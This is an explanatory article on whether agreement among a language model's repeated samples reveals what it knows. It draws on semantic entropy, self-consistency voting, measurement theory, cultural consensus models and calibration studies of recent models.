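# Does agreement across a language model's samples reveal what it knows?

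## Asking a model the same question many times

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its answers depend partly on chance, so ten replies to the same question may all match, or several may contradict one another. Since about 2022, researchers have used this variation as a clue to what a model knows. They infer that a model knows the answer if it names the same city in every reply, and suspect a guess if the city keeps changing. This method is convenient because it requires only the replies, but the inference can fail. A repeated answer is direct evidence only of what measurement theory calls reliability, getting the same result again, and not of validity, measuring the right thing.

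### From one prompt to many answers

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a model responds to a prompt, the text a user gives it. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Those numbers pass through a chain of computations called layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then uses the numbers at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a tiny one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

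The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.8 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.95, the answer has probability 0.76. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over every possible answer. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so the distribution is too large to write out. It is still possible to draw answers from it at random, and each answer drawn is called a sample.

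A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, which produces the greedy answer. Repeating any question at this setting gives the same answer every time, apart from differences caused by small numerical quirks of the hardware, so a figure for how often samples match means little without the temperature.

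Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but the resulting answer may not be the most likely one overall. Suppose the first token is "New" with probability 0.6 and "Boston" with probability 0.4, and that "York", "Haven" and "Orleans" are about equally likely after "New". Greedy decoding starts with "New" and gives a city that would appear in about two samples out of ten, while "Boston" would appear in about four. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) cites this kind of locally optimal choice as one reason to doubt that a single generated answer is enough to establish what a model knows.

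Most studies of repeated answers sample at or somewhat below temperature 1. For example, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, changing only the random seed between draws and excluding very unlikely tokens. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt. In one of their examples, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly named the target of the drug sotorasib as the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D.

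### Counting by meaning

Judging answers by how similar their text is would match those two drug targets, which differ by a single letter, and separate "Paris" from "The capital of France is Paris", which mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed comparing meanings instead. Two answers match if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. The check has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.

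In practice, a second language model does the checking. It takes the samples one at a time and compares each with a member of every group formed so far. A sample joins the group it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none. Kuhn and his co-authors labelled 300 answers by hand and found their checker right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The two-way test can be too strict. When a model was asked what year the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the procedure put the answers in separate groups and counted them as disagreeing, though a human reader would not.

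With the groups in hand, agreement is the share of samples that fall in the largest one. Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over all the groups:

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

C runs over the meaning groups, and p(C) is the probability of a group. One can estimate p(C) by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group or, more simply, by counting the share of samples that fall in it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If ten samples split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total entropy of about 0.80 nats. Ten identical answers form a single group with probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0.

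| How ten samples split | Agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Three rows in the table have the same agreement but different entropies, because agreement doesn't depend on how the minority answers are split. Grouping answers by meaning can change the entropy a lot. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If they are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", grouping merges it with the first and the entropy falls to 0.33.

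Researchers commonly draw only ten samples per question. A model that gives a different answer one time in ten will still produce ten matching samples in about 35% of attempts. The measured entropy is then 0, although the true value is 0.33, so a zero from ten samples is weaker evidence than it looks, even about the model's own output. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, therefore treat the estimate as noisy and track its uncertainty. Their estimator needed only 59% as many samples to detect false answers equally well.

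### Where the practice came from

Repeated sampling first became popular as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 solutions per problem at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and took a majority vote over the final answers. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, lead to the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% with greedy answers to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that solution made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities after adjusting for length.

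In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used agreement between samples to judge an answer rather than to choose one. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages at temperature 0, then drew 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. A sentence in the original passage scored badly if the other versions didn't support it. They reasoned that because the web text used in training says so much about Lionel Messi, the model should put most of its probability on "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", it should spread its probability evenly over many professions, so any one it samples is likely to be false. Semantic entropy, introduced the same year, measures the spread of answers as a single number.

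Majority voting improves accuracy whenever the most common answer is right more often than the greedy one, even if many unanimous answers are wrong. The later use of agreement, as a sign of knowledge, also requires that unanimity on a particular question be evidence that the answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed, and excluded errors that a model makes consistently.

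### Stated confidence and probes

Measuring agreement has two main alternatives. The more obvious one is to ask the model how confident it is, in words or numbers. This stated confidence takes one short reply, whereas measuring agreement takes ten or more. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note that the reported figures depend on how the request is worded and tend to be high, round numbers. A related method uses the model's probabilities instead of the confidence it states. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, such as George Washington for the first US president, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They then measured the probability the model gave to the option "True", called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt,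 P(True) was mostly near 50%. It became more useful when the prompt included five of the model's own samples for comparison, but this version also depends on sampling.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the answer will be correct, from numbers inside the network rather than from its output. It might use the numbers at the last token in some layer, for example. A probe must first be trained on questions with known answers, and it needs access to the network's internals, which companies selling access to their models often do not provide. Once trained, it takes very little compute to run. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to using a brain scan to tell whether a person believes a claim. However, the classifier may learn the wrong feature. In earlier work, they tested probes that had separated true from false statements with over 80% accuracy on negated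 sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on negations, which suggests that the probes had learned a feature that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

### Scoring a confidence signal

Comparisons of these signals often use two measures. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a signal scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

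A signal is well calibrated if, of 100 answers given 70% confidence, about 70 are right. The usual way to turn agreement into a confidence, as Lin and colleagues describe it, is to use the vote share directly, so that seven matching samples out of ten become 70%. The sampling procedure doesn't guarantee that answers with that vote share are right 70% of the time, so this has to be checked against known answers. A common summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the error is 0.10.

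A signal can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a model is right on 60% of a set of questions, a signal that returns 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. A signal that gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is very poorly calibrated. Both measures also describe whole sets of questions, so agreement can have a high AUROC even if the model repeats a minority of its wrong answers in every sample.

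### What "the model knows it" can mean

People who say that a model knows something may mean that it reliably answers correctly. Kadavath and colleagues measured this as the share of temperature-1 samples that are correct, so 20 right out of 30 gives two thirds. This is the sense of knowing closest to agreement, but agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. When a question has one right answer, the two measures constrain each other. If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, the share correct can only be 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 or 0. Low agreement therefore shows that the model doesn't reliably answer correctly. Full agreement shows only that its answers are either all right or all wrong. When a question has many right answers, a model can often be right despite low agreement. The researcher Owain Evans gave the example of asking for a composite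 number between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would be right about three times in four, with hardly any agreement and no arithmetic.

In a looser sense, which Gekhman and colleagues use, a model knows an answer if it ranks that answer above the wrong ones. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. The model ranks the right answer first, yet only about 30% of its samples agree on it and the rest are wrong. Weak agreement is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge in this sense. Strong agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence, but only about the ranking by output probability, since P(True) or a probe might rank the same answers differently.

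In the most demanding sense, a model knows something if it holds a stable internal state about the matter and uses it. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies definitions from epistemology to language models, includes Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is simply true belief. Even on this view, a lucky guess is not knowledge, because it lacks the related beliefs that make something a belief. For language models, Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, each of which can be met to some degree. A belief-like state should be accurate where the model ought to be right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output.

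Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) test parts of that list in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* They recorded the internal state of 16 models just before each began to answer, then changed the question's wording, format, context or language and measured how far the state moved. They also tested whether answers stayed correct under kinds of change not used to measure stability. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had originally answered correctly, those with more stable states stayed correct 83.8% of the time, compared with 66.3% for those with less stable states. Correct answers therefore differ in the stability of the internal states behind them, but this result is a correlation and does not establish that the model relied on those states.

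In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used models' responses to study whether beliefs guide their behavior. They gave models 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some requests were for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case and tested whether it could predict responses they had held back. It ranked those responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is good evidence that something like a belief guides behavior, though a belief can guide behavior consistently and still be false.

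Sampling a single prompt repeatedly reveals little about this last sense of knowing. Random draws begin only after the model has processed the prompt, so all ten samples start from the same internal state. However well they agree, they cannot show whether that state would persist if the prompt were reworded.

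## What measurement theory says about agreement

Drawing ten samples from one prompt repeats the same measurement ten times, and psychologists have more than a century of theory about what repetition can establish. Their field, psychometrics, measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names reliability and validity as the field's two basic requirements.

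Random errors change from one repetition of a measurement to the next and lower its reliability. Systematic errors shift every repetition in the same direction and lower its validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to language models that grade other models' work. Repeating a measurement exposes random errors because the results differ, but it doesn't expose a systematic error, because the repetitions all share it and still agree.

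### Observed scores and true scores

In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested that examiners could borrow the theory of errors that astronomers used for their observations. His main example was the marking of student essays. He treated the average judgement of competent critics as the true mark, and each critic's departure from it as error. Psychologists later built the idea into classical test theory, which starts from one equation:

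X = T + E

The observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. The true score is the average of the observed scores over endless independent repetitions. Errors therefore average zero and are uncorrelated with true scores, and the variances add up: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the true-score share of the variance:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

A "true score" is the long-run average of whatever an instrument produces. In *Measuring the Mind* (2005), Denny Borsboom considered the term a serious contender for misnomer of the century, because it suggests that the score is the real or valid one. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin, in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water. It shows its maximum of about 107°F every time, so that is its true score, even though the water is at 212°F.

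With people, the endless repetitions are a thought experiment, because anyone who answers a question twice remembers the first time. A language model starts each sample afresh from the same prompt, so researchers can carry out the repetitions. This makes a model's true scores unusually easy to estimate, but it doesn't bring them any closer to the correct answers.

### The ceiling on validity

Suppose a score X is meant to track some outside fact C. Random error is unrelated to C, so it weakens the correlation between them. The correlation between the observed score X and C equals the correlation between the true score T and C multiplied by the square root of the reliability. No correlation exceeds 1, so validity, here meaning the correlation between X and C, cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. In an example Lin uses, a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate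 at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with any criterion, even one measured perfectly.

Reliability therefore limits how high validity can be, but doesn't guarantee that validity is high. Suppose a model judges a long list of statements, half of them true. It answers "true" in 90% of samples for half of the list and in 10% for the other half. If each sample scores 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", the true scores are 0.9 and 0.1, with a variance of 0.16, and the observed scores have a variance of 0.25. Reliability is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, and its square root, 0.80, is the maximum validity. How close the model comes to that maximum depends on which statements it usually calls true.

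| Statements on which the model leans the wrong way | Correlation with the facts, one sample | Average of ten samples | Endless samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has the same reliability, 0.64 for one sample and 0.95 for the average of ten. Someone who saw only the samples could not tell which row applied. Averaging helps a lot if the model leans the right way on every statement. If it leans the wrong way on a quarter of them, averaging ten samples raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.49, and more samples cannot raise it past 0.50.

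Some current models are so repeatable that the ceiling excludes almost nothing. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how 340 survey respondents would answer, with ten runs for each. Run-to-run reliability, which is calculated without the respondents' actual answers, ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one survey item to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. A reliability of 0.98 puts the ceiling at 0.99.

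A reliability coefficient also depends on the questions. If the list above contained only statements that the model calls true 90% of the time, every true score would be 0.9, so their variance and the reliability would both be zero, although the model would still give each statement the same answer nine times in ten. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same dependence in practice. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists, a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223. Even verdicts with no errors produced only 0.5231. In simulations with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the graded answers differed in quality. Raw agreement on a single question avoids this problem because it doesn't involve other questions, but it still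 measures only repeatability.

### What ten samples estimate

For a single question, the quantity behind the samples is p, the probability that the model gives a particular answer to that exact prompt at that temperature. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) follows the usual practice of estimating p from the observed share among k samples. The standard error of that estimate is

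√(p(1 − p)/k)

With p = 0.7 and ten samples, the standard error is 0.145, so an observed share between about 0.4 and 1.0 would not be surprising. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the standard error.

The formula fails when all the samples match, which is the case where people most want to use it. If ten out of ten match, the observed share is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, even though ten samples can't determine p exactly. A better approach is to find how low p could be without making that result surprising. The chance of ten matches on the answer is p¹⁰, which is about 5% when p = 0.74. Ten out of ten is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that would give some other answer about a quarter of the time.

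| Samples | Standard error if p = 0.7 | Lowest p compatible with all samples matching (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

Researchers who evaluate language models often skip even this arithmetic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

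Drawing more samples reduces only the uncertainty about p. The formula works because the samples are independent draws from one distribution, but that doesn't make them independent evidence about the fact in question. Lin warns against the corresponding mistake in psychology, where a researcher treats 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants and gets confidence intervals that are far too narrow. A thousand samples that all name the same city show that p is very close to 1, but they are hardly better evidence of where the city is than the first fifty were.

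### Repeatability at temperature zero

Anyone who controls the sampling settings can raise agreement as far as they like by lowering the temperature, which concentrates the samples on the most common answer without changing what the model knows. In the true-or-false example, a model at temperature 0 would give its preferred answer every time instead of 90% of the time, raising reliability from 0.64 to 1. If that answer were wrong for a quarter of the statements, the correlation with the facts would be only 0.50.

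Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that greedy decoding hides a model's uncertainty without reducing it. Greedy decoding always picks a token with probability 0.51 over a rival with 0.49, and the output looks the same as if the probabilities had been 0.99 and 0.01. Repeated runs can still differ. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy at temperature 0. If engineers removed those differences completely, asking again would return the same output and add no information.

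Lin discusses a stricter, causal account of validity, on which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it produce changes in the score. Agreement may well meet this standard, because a model that learns a fact will usually start to give the same answer more often. But a lower temperature, a misconception repeated throughout the training text, or a tendency to choose option B when uncertain can also raise agreement. Inferring knowledge from agreement therefore requires some reason to think that these other causes did not produce it.

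### When agreement does reveal knowledge

A good theoretical case for inferring knowledge from agreement comes from anthropology. An anthropologist who asks villagers about plants or diseases often has no answer key. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to work out who knows the subject and what the right answers are, using only the pattern of agreement among the people asked.

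Their model supposes that each informant i knows the answer to any given question with probability Dᵢ, called competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among L options. An informant is then right with probability Dᵢ + (1 − Dᵢ)/L. Two informants i and j can give matching answers in several ways. Both know the answer, with probability DᵢDⱼ. One knows and the other guesses correctly, with probability Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/L + Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/L. Or both guess and happen to pick the same option, with probability (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/L. Adding these together gives

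P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

An investigator can observe the share of matches, M, and solve for the unknown part:

DᵢDⱼ = (L·M − 1)/(L − 1)

If two equally competent informants answer questions with four options and match on 73% of them, then D² = (4 × 0.73 − 1)/3 = 0.64 and D = 0.8, meaning each knows 80% of the answers. With lucky guesses, each gets 85% right. When they match, they are right about 99% of the time, because they match on a wrong answer only when both guess and pick the same wrong option. If their competences differ, a third informant provides enough pairs to solve for each person's competence.

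The method did well when its inventors tried it on questions with known answers. They gave 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions to 41 students. Competence estimated from matches alone correlated 0.93 with competence calculated from the answer key, and the method recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. Answers from four students were enough to recover 37. On a university examination with five options per question, the two measures of competence correlated 0.98.

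Anthropology also has evidence on how consistently people agree with themselves, which is closer to repeated sampling. James Boster led Aguaruna informants in Peru through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc growing there, then repeated the test. Romney and colleagues report that the people who agreed most with the group also agreed most with themselves on the retest. People who know the plants name them more consistently than people who don't.

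By the same reasoning, agreement across a language model's samples is strong evidence of knowledge only if a model that doesn't know the answer scatters its guesses. If a model either knew an answer or guessed evenly among four options, ten guesses would all match about four times in a million. Ten matching samples would then be close to proof of knowledge, and closer still for open questions with thousands of possible answers. SelfCheckGPT relies on a similar assumption when it expects a model to scatter its guesses about an obscure John Smith.

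### Informants that share one set of weights

The consensus model depends on three assumptions. *Common truth* means that one answer key applies to everyone. *Local independence* means that, once the right answer is known, one informant's response carries no information about another's. *Equal difficulty* means that an informant's competence is the same on every question. The calculation above also assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the options.

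Samples from a language model satisfy common truth on factual questions. They violate equal difficulty, but simulations by Romney and colleagues suggest that the method tolerates fairly large violations. The samples violate local independence more seriously. When villagers have learned about plants from different relatives and in different gardens, one person's mistake does little to predict another's. But all of a language model's samples come from a single set of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If one sample gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the next is therefore much more likely to do so too.

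The 73% example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a model has a favourite option on every question and gives it probability 0.85, with 0.05 for each of the other three. Two samples match with probability 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73, as before, so the formula again returns a competence of 0.8 and an expected accuracy of 85%. But the match probability is the same whether or not the favourite is correct. If it is correct on only 60% of the questions, the samples are right 53% of the time.

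Romney and his co-authors advised checking that a single underlying factor explains the matches among informants, since a group with two conflicting bodies of belief would show a second factor. When 23 informants in Guatemala sorted diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, no single factor emerged, and the researchers concluded that the informants shared no coherent belief on the matter. Samples from one prompt would pass this check every time, whatever the model knows. Any two samples have the same expected rate of matching as any other two, which is the pattern a single factor produces. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) observe in *Carefully Considering Culture* that perfectly uniform answers give almost total consensus and leave no basis for estimating each respondent's competence.

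People can also share a mistake. The method got one question wrong with the 41 students because most of them said that the surname of the star of *Spartacus* was Burton, when the star was Kirk Douglas. Romney and colleagues wrote that nobody can guard completely against such errors, and that their method copes badly with informants who "know" wrong answers. This was an occasional problem on a test taken by dozens of people. When one model is the only informant, every error it holds firmly will make its samples agree on a wrong answer.

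### What a majority vote converges on

Majority voting has the same weakness. Taking more samples in self-consistency voting does not necessarily make a correct majority more likely. Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, assumes that voters are independent and that each is right more often than not.

As the number of samples on a question grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives to that answer. With enough samples, the winner is the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong answer otherwise, a single sample is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 samples about 75% and a majority of 101 samples about 98%. If the probabilities are swapped, those figures become 40%, about 25% and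 about 2%.

As the number of samples grows, accuracy under voting therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Voting can improve accuracy a great deal, as it did for PaLM-540B on school mathematics, because on many questions the right answer is the most common one but a single sample often misses it. Once the most common answer to each question reliably wins the vote, further samples don't change the result. The vote share then describes how often the model gives the winning answer, which can be very often even when that answer is wrong.

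### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Unanimity can still be useful evidence when some unanimous answers are wrong. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions ten times each. On 700 of them, all ten samples match, and the shared answer is right on 600 (86%). On the other 300, the samples differ, and the most common answer is right on 90 (30%).

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
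| Unanimous | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Scattered | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| All questions | 690 | 310 | 69% |

A user who accepted only unanimous answers would cut the error rate from 31% to 14% but get no answer to 300 questions. The correlation between unanimity and being right is 0.55, which is respectable for this kind of signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested twelve settings and found that the correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in all of them but never above 0.6.

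The AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher agreement, with ties counted as half. The right answer is unanimous and the wrong one scattered in 600 × 210 = 126,000 of the 213,900 pairs, or 59%. In another 37%, both are unanimous or both are scattered, so the AUROC is about 0.77. Many readers would take that as a sign that agreement detects errors fairly well.

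That average combines two very different results. Against the 210 scattered errors alone, the AUROC is 0.93. Against the 100 unanimous errors alone, it is 0.43, a little worse than guessing, because the 600 unanimous right answers tie with those errors and the 90 scattered right answers score lower. A researcher could improve the overall AUROC by adding questions that make the model's answers scatter, but agreement would be no better at catching the unanimous errors. The figure of 100 is invented, and how many errors real models repeat in every sample has to be measured.

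The 86% doesn't carry over to other sets of questions either. Unanimity is 2.7 times as common among the right answers in this example (600 of 690) as among the wrong ones (100 of 310). If that ratio stayed the same on a harder set where the model got only 30% right, the same ten-out-of-ten vote would be right 54% of the time.

### What each kind of repetition averages out

All the repetitions so far have changed only the random seed. Researchers can also repeat a question in different words, in a different context or with a different model. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, extends classical test theory to such cases. It replaces the single error term E with one for each condition that could have been different, and researchers estimate how much each contributes. Averaging over a condition shrinks the errors that come from that condition,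 but not those that stay the same while it varies.

| What changes between repetitions | Errors that averaging reduces | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Chance in picking tokens | Any that come from the prompt or the model |
| Wording | Quirks of one phrasing | Mistakes the model makes however one asks |
| Context | Influence of one set of surrounding text | Mistakes the model makes in every context |
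| Model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that the models share |

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulates three models scoring 120 written requests by learners of English for appropriateness, each using four versions of the instructions and five runs per version. Repeated runs with the same model and instructions agree closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. But the score from one model, one version and one run has a generalizability coefficient of only 0.74. This coefficient is the share of variance in the scores that would remain if the model, instructions and run all changed.

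The gap depends on what counts as signal. Real differences between the learners' requests have a variance of 1.089. Variation between runs adds 0.108, and differences in how models and instructions rank the requests add 0.278, mostly from the models. If every run uses the same model and instructions, that 0.278 repeats from run to run and looks like signal, so the coefficient is (1.089 + 0.278)/1.475 = 0.93. If the 0.278 is counted as error, the coefficient is 1.089/1.475 = 0.74. Five runs with the same model and instructions raise this to 0.78, but no number of runs can raise it above 0.80, because more runs shrink only the 0.108. Four single runs, one for each combination of two models and two versions of the instructions, raise it to 0.88.

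Messing found a similar pattern in real data, from language models judging whether other models' responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and judges' disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, asking everything three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spreading the same number of calls over more questions and wordings. These results concern averages over many questions, where the noise from single runs largely cancels out. On one question that noise can be large, so repeated sampling is more useful for finding out how settled a particular answer is.

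The way samples are repeated has to suit the claim they are meant to support. Zhu notes that agreement across samples at one prompt cannot show whether a judge's decisions depend on its instructions, because testing that requires varying the instructions. A similar problem arises when someone asks a model the same question five times in one conversation. The earlier answers become part of the prompt for the later ones, and Lin points out that this creates pressure to stay coherent. Agreement may then show only that the model is staying consistent with its earlier answers.

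Changing the model is the closest equivalent to adding a new informant, and it restores some of the independence that the consensus model needs. How much it restores depends on where the models' errors come from, since developers train them on overlapping text. Kishore built a shared flaw into the simulation by making all three models score longer requests higher than human raters did. With four versions of the instructions and three models, the coefficient rose to 0.93 and the average scores correlated 0.88 with the human ones. The flaw was not visible in either figure and appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of the requests.

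Pothugunta and Lalor had ten language models answer questions from the World Values Survey as people from ten countries would, with six prompts each. On attitudes to science and technology, the models agreed with one another more closely than the human respondents did. Their consensus answer matched the human consensus on 48% of the questions for countries with a single dominant culture and 36% for more diverse countries.

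## How often agreement goes with being right

Researchers have to test how often a model's unanimous answers are wrong, because measurement theory cannot settle it. They ask the model questions with known answers and compare agreement with accuracy. In most such tests, answers with higher agreement are right more often. The size of the difference depends heavily on the questions, and also on the model and the sampling settings.

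### One hundred samples per question

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). To check whether answers given more often were more likely to be right, they asked OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and took the most frequent answer. They sorted the questions into 30 equal groups by how frequent that answer was and measured the accuracy of each group.

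For every model, answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, accuracy roughly equaled frequency, so an answer that came up in 70 of 100 samples was right about 70% of the time. The smaller models, o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, were less well calibrated than their larger versions.

The match between frequency and accuracy for o1-preview may be partly due to how the researchers counted answers. They grouped answers by matching text, and grouping them by meaning would have raised some of the frequencies, perhaps above the accuracy. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the questions have a wrong or disputable reference answer, so a few of the unanimous answers marked wrong are probably correct.

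SimpleQA's question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. If a model gets a question right with probability p, and all four answers come from that model, the question survives with probability 1 − p⁴. A question that the model always gets wrong always survives, while one that it gets right 90% of the time survives 34% of the time, and one that it gets right 99% of the time survives 4% of the time. The filter therefore removes most of the questions that GPT-4 would answer correctly in every sample and keeps all those that it would answer wrongly in every sample. For models similar to GPT-4, this makes SimpleQA an unusually hard test of whether high agreement goes with being right. Even so, answers that a model gave more often were more likely to be correct.

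### Five models from 2026

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with commercial models from early 2026. They drew 50 samples per question and had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning. The questions came from SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) and PopQA (questions about obscure people, places and works). The table gives each model's accuracy and its calibration error, the average gap between agreement and accuracy.

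| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | Error | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Error | PopQA accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.47 | 40% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.46 | 51% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.18 | 15% | 0.54 | 51% | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 23% | 0.36 | 7% | 0.60 | 41% | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.52 | 5% | 0.69 | 39% | 0.48 |

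None of these models comes close to the calibration of o1-preview. On SimpleQA, Claude's agreement averaged 83.5%, but its most common answer was right only 48.2% of the time. Even if all its right answers had been unanimous, its wrong answers would still have averaged 68% agreement. On Humanity's Last Exam, Mistral Large got about one question in twenty right, so its calibration error of 0.69 is possible only if its agreement averaged at least 63%.

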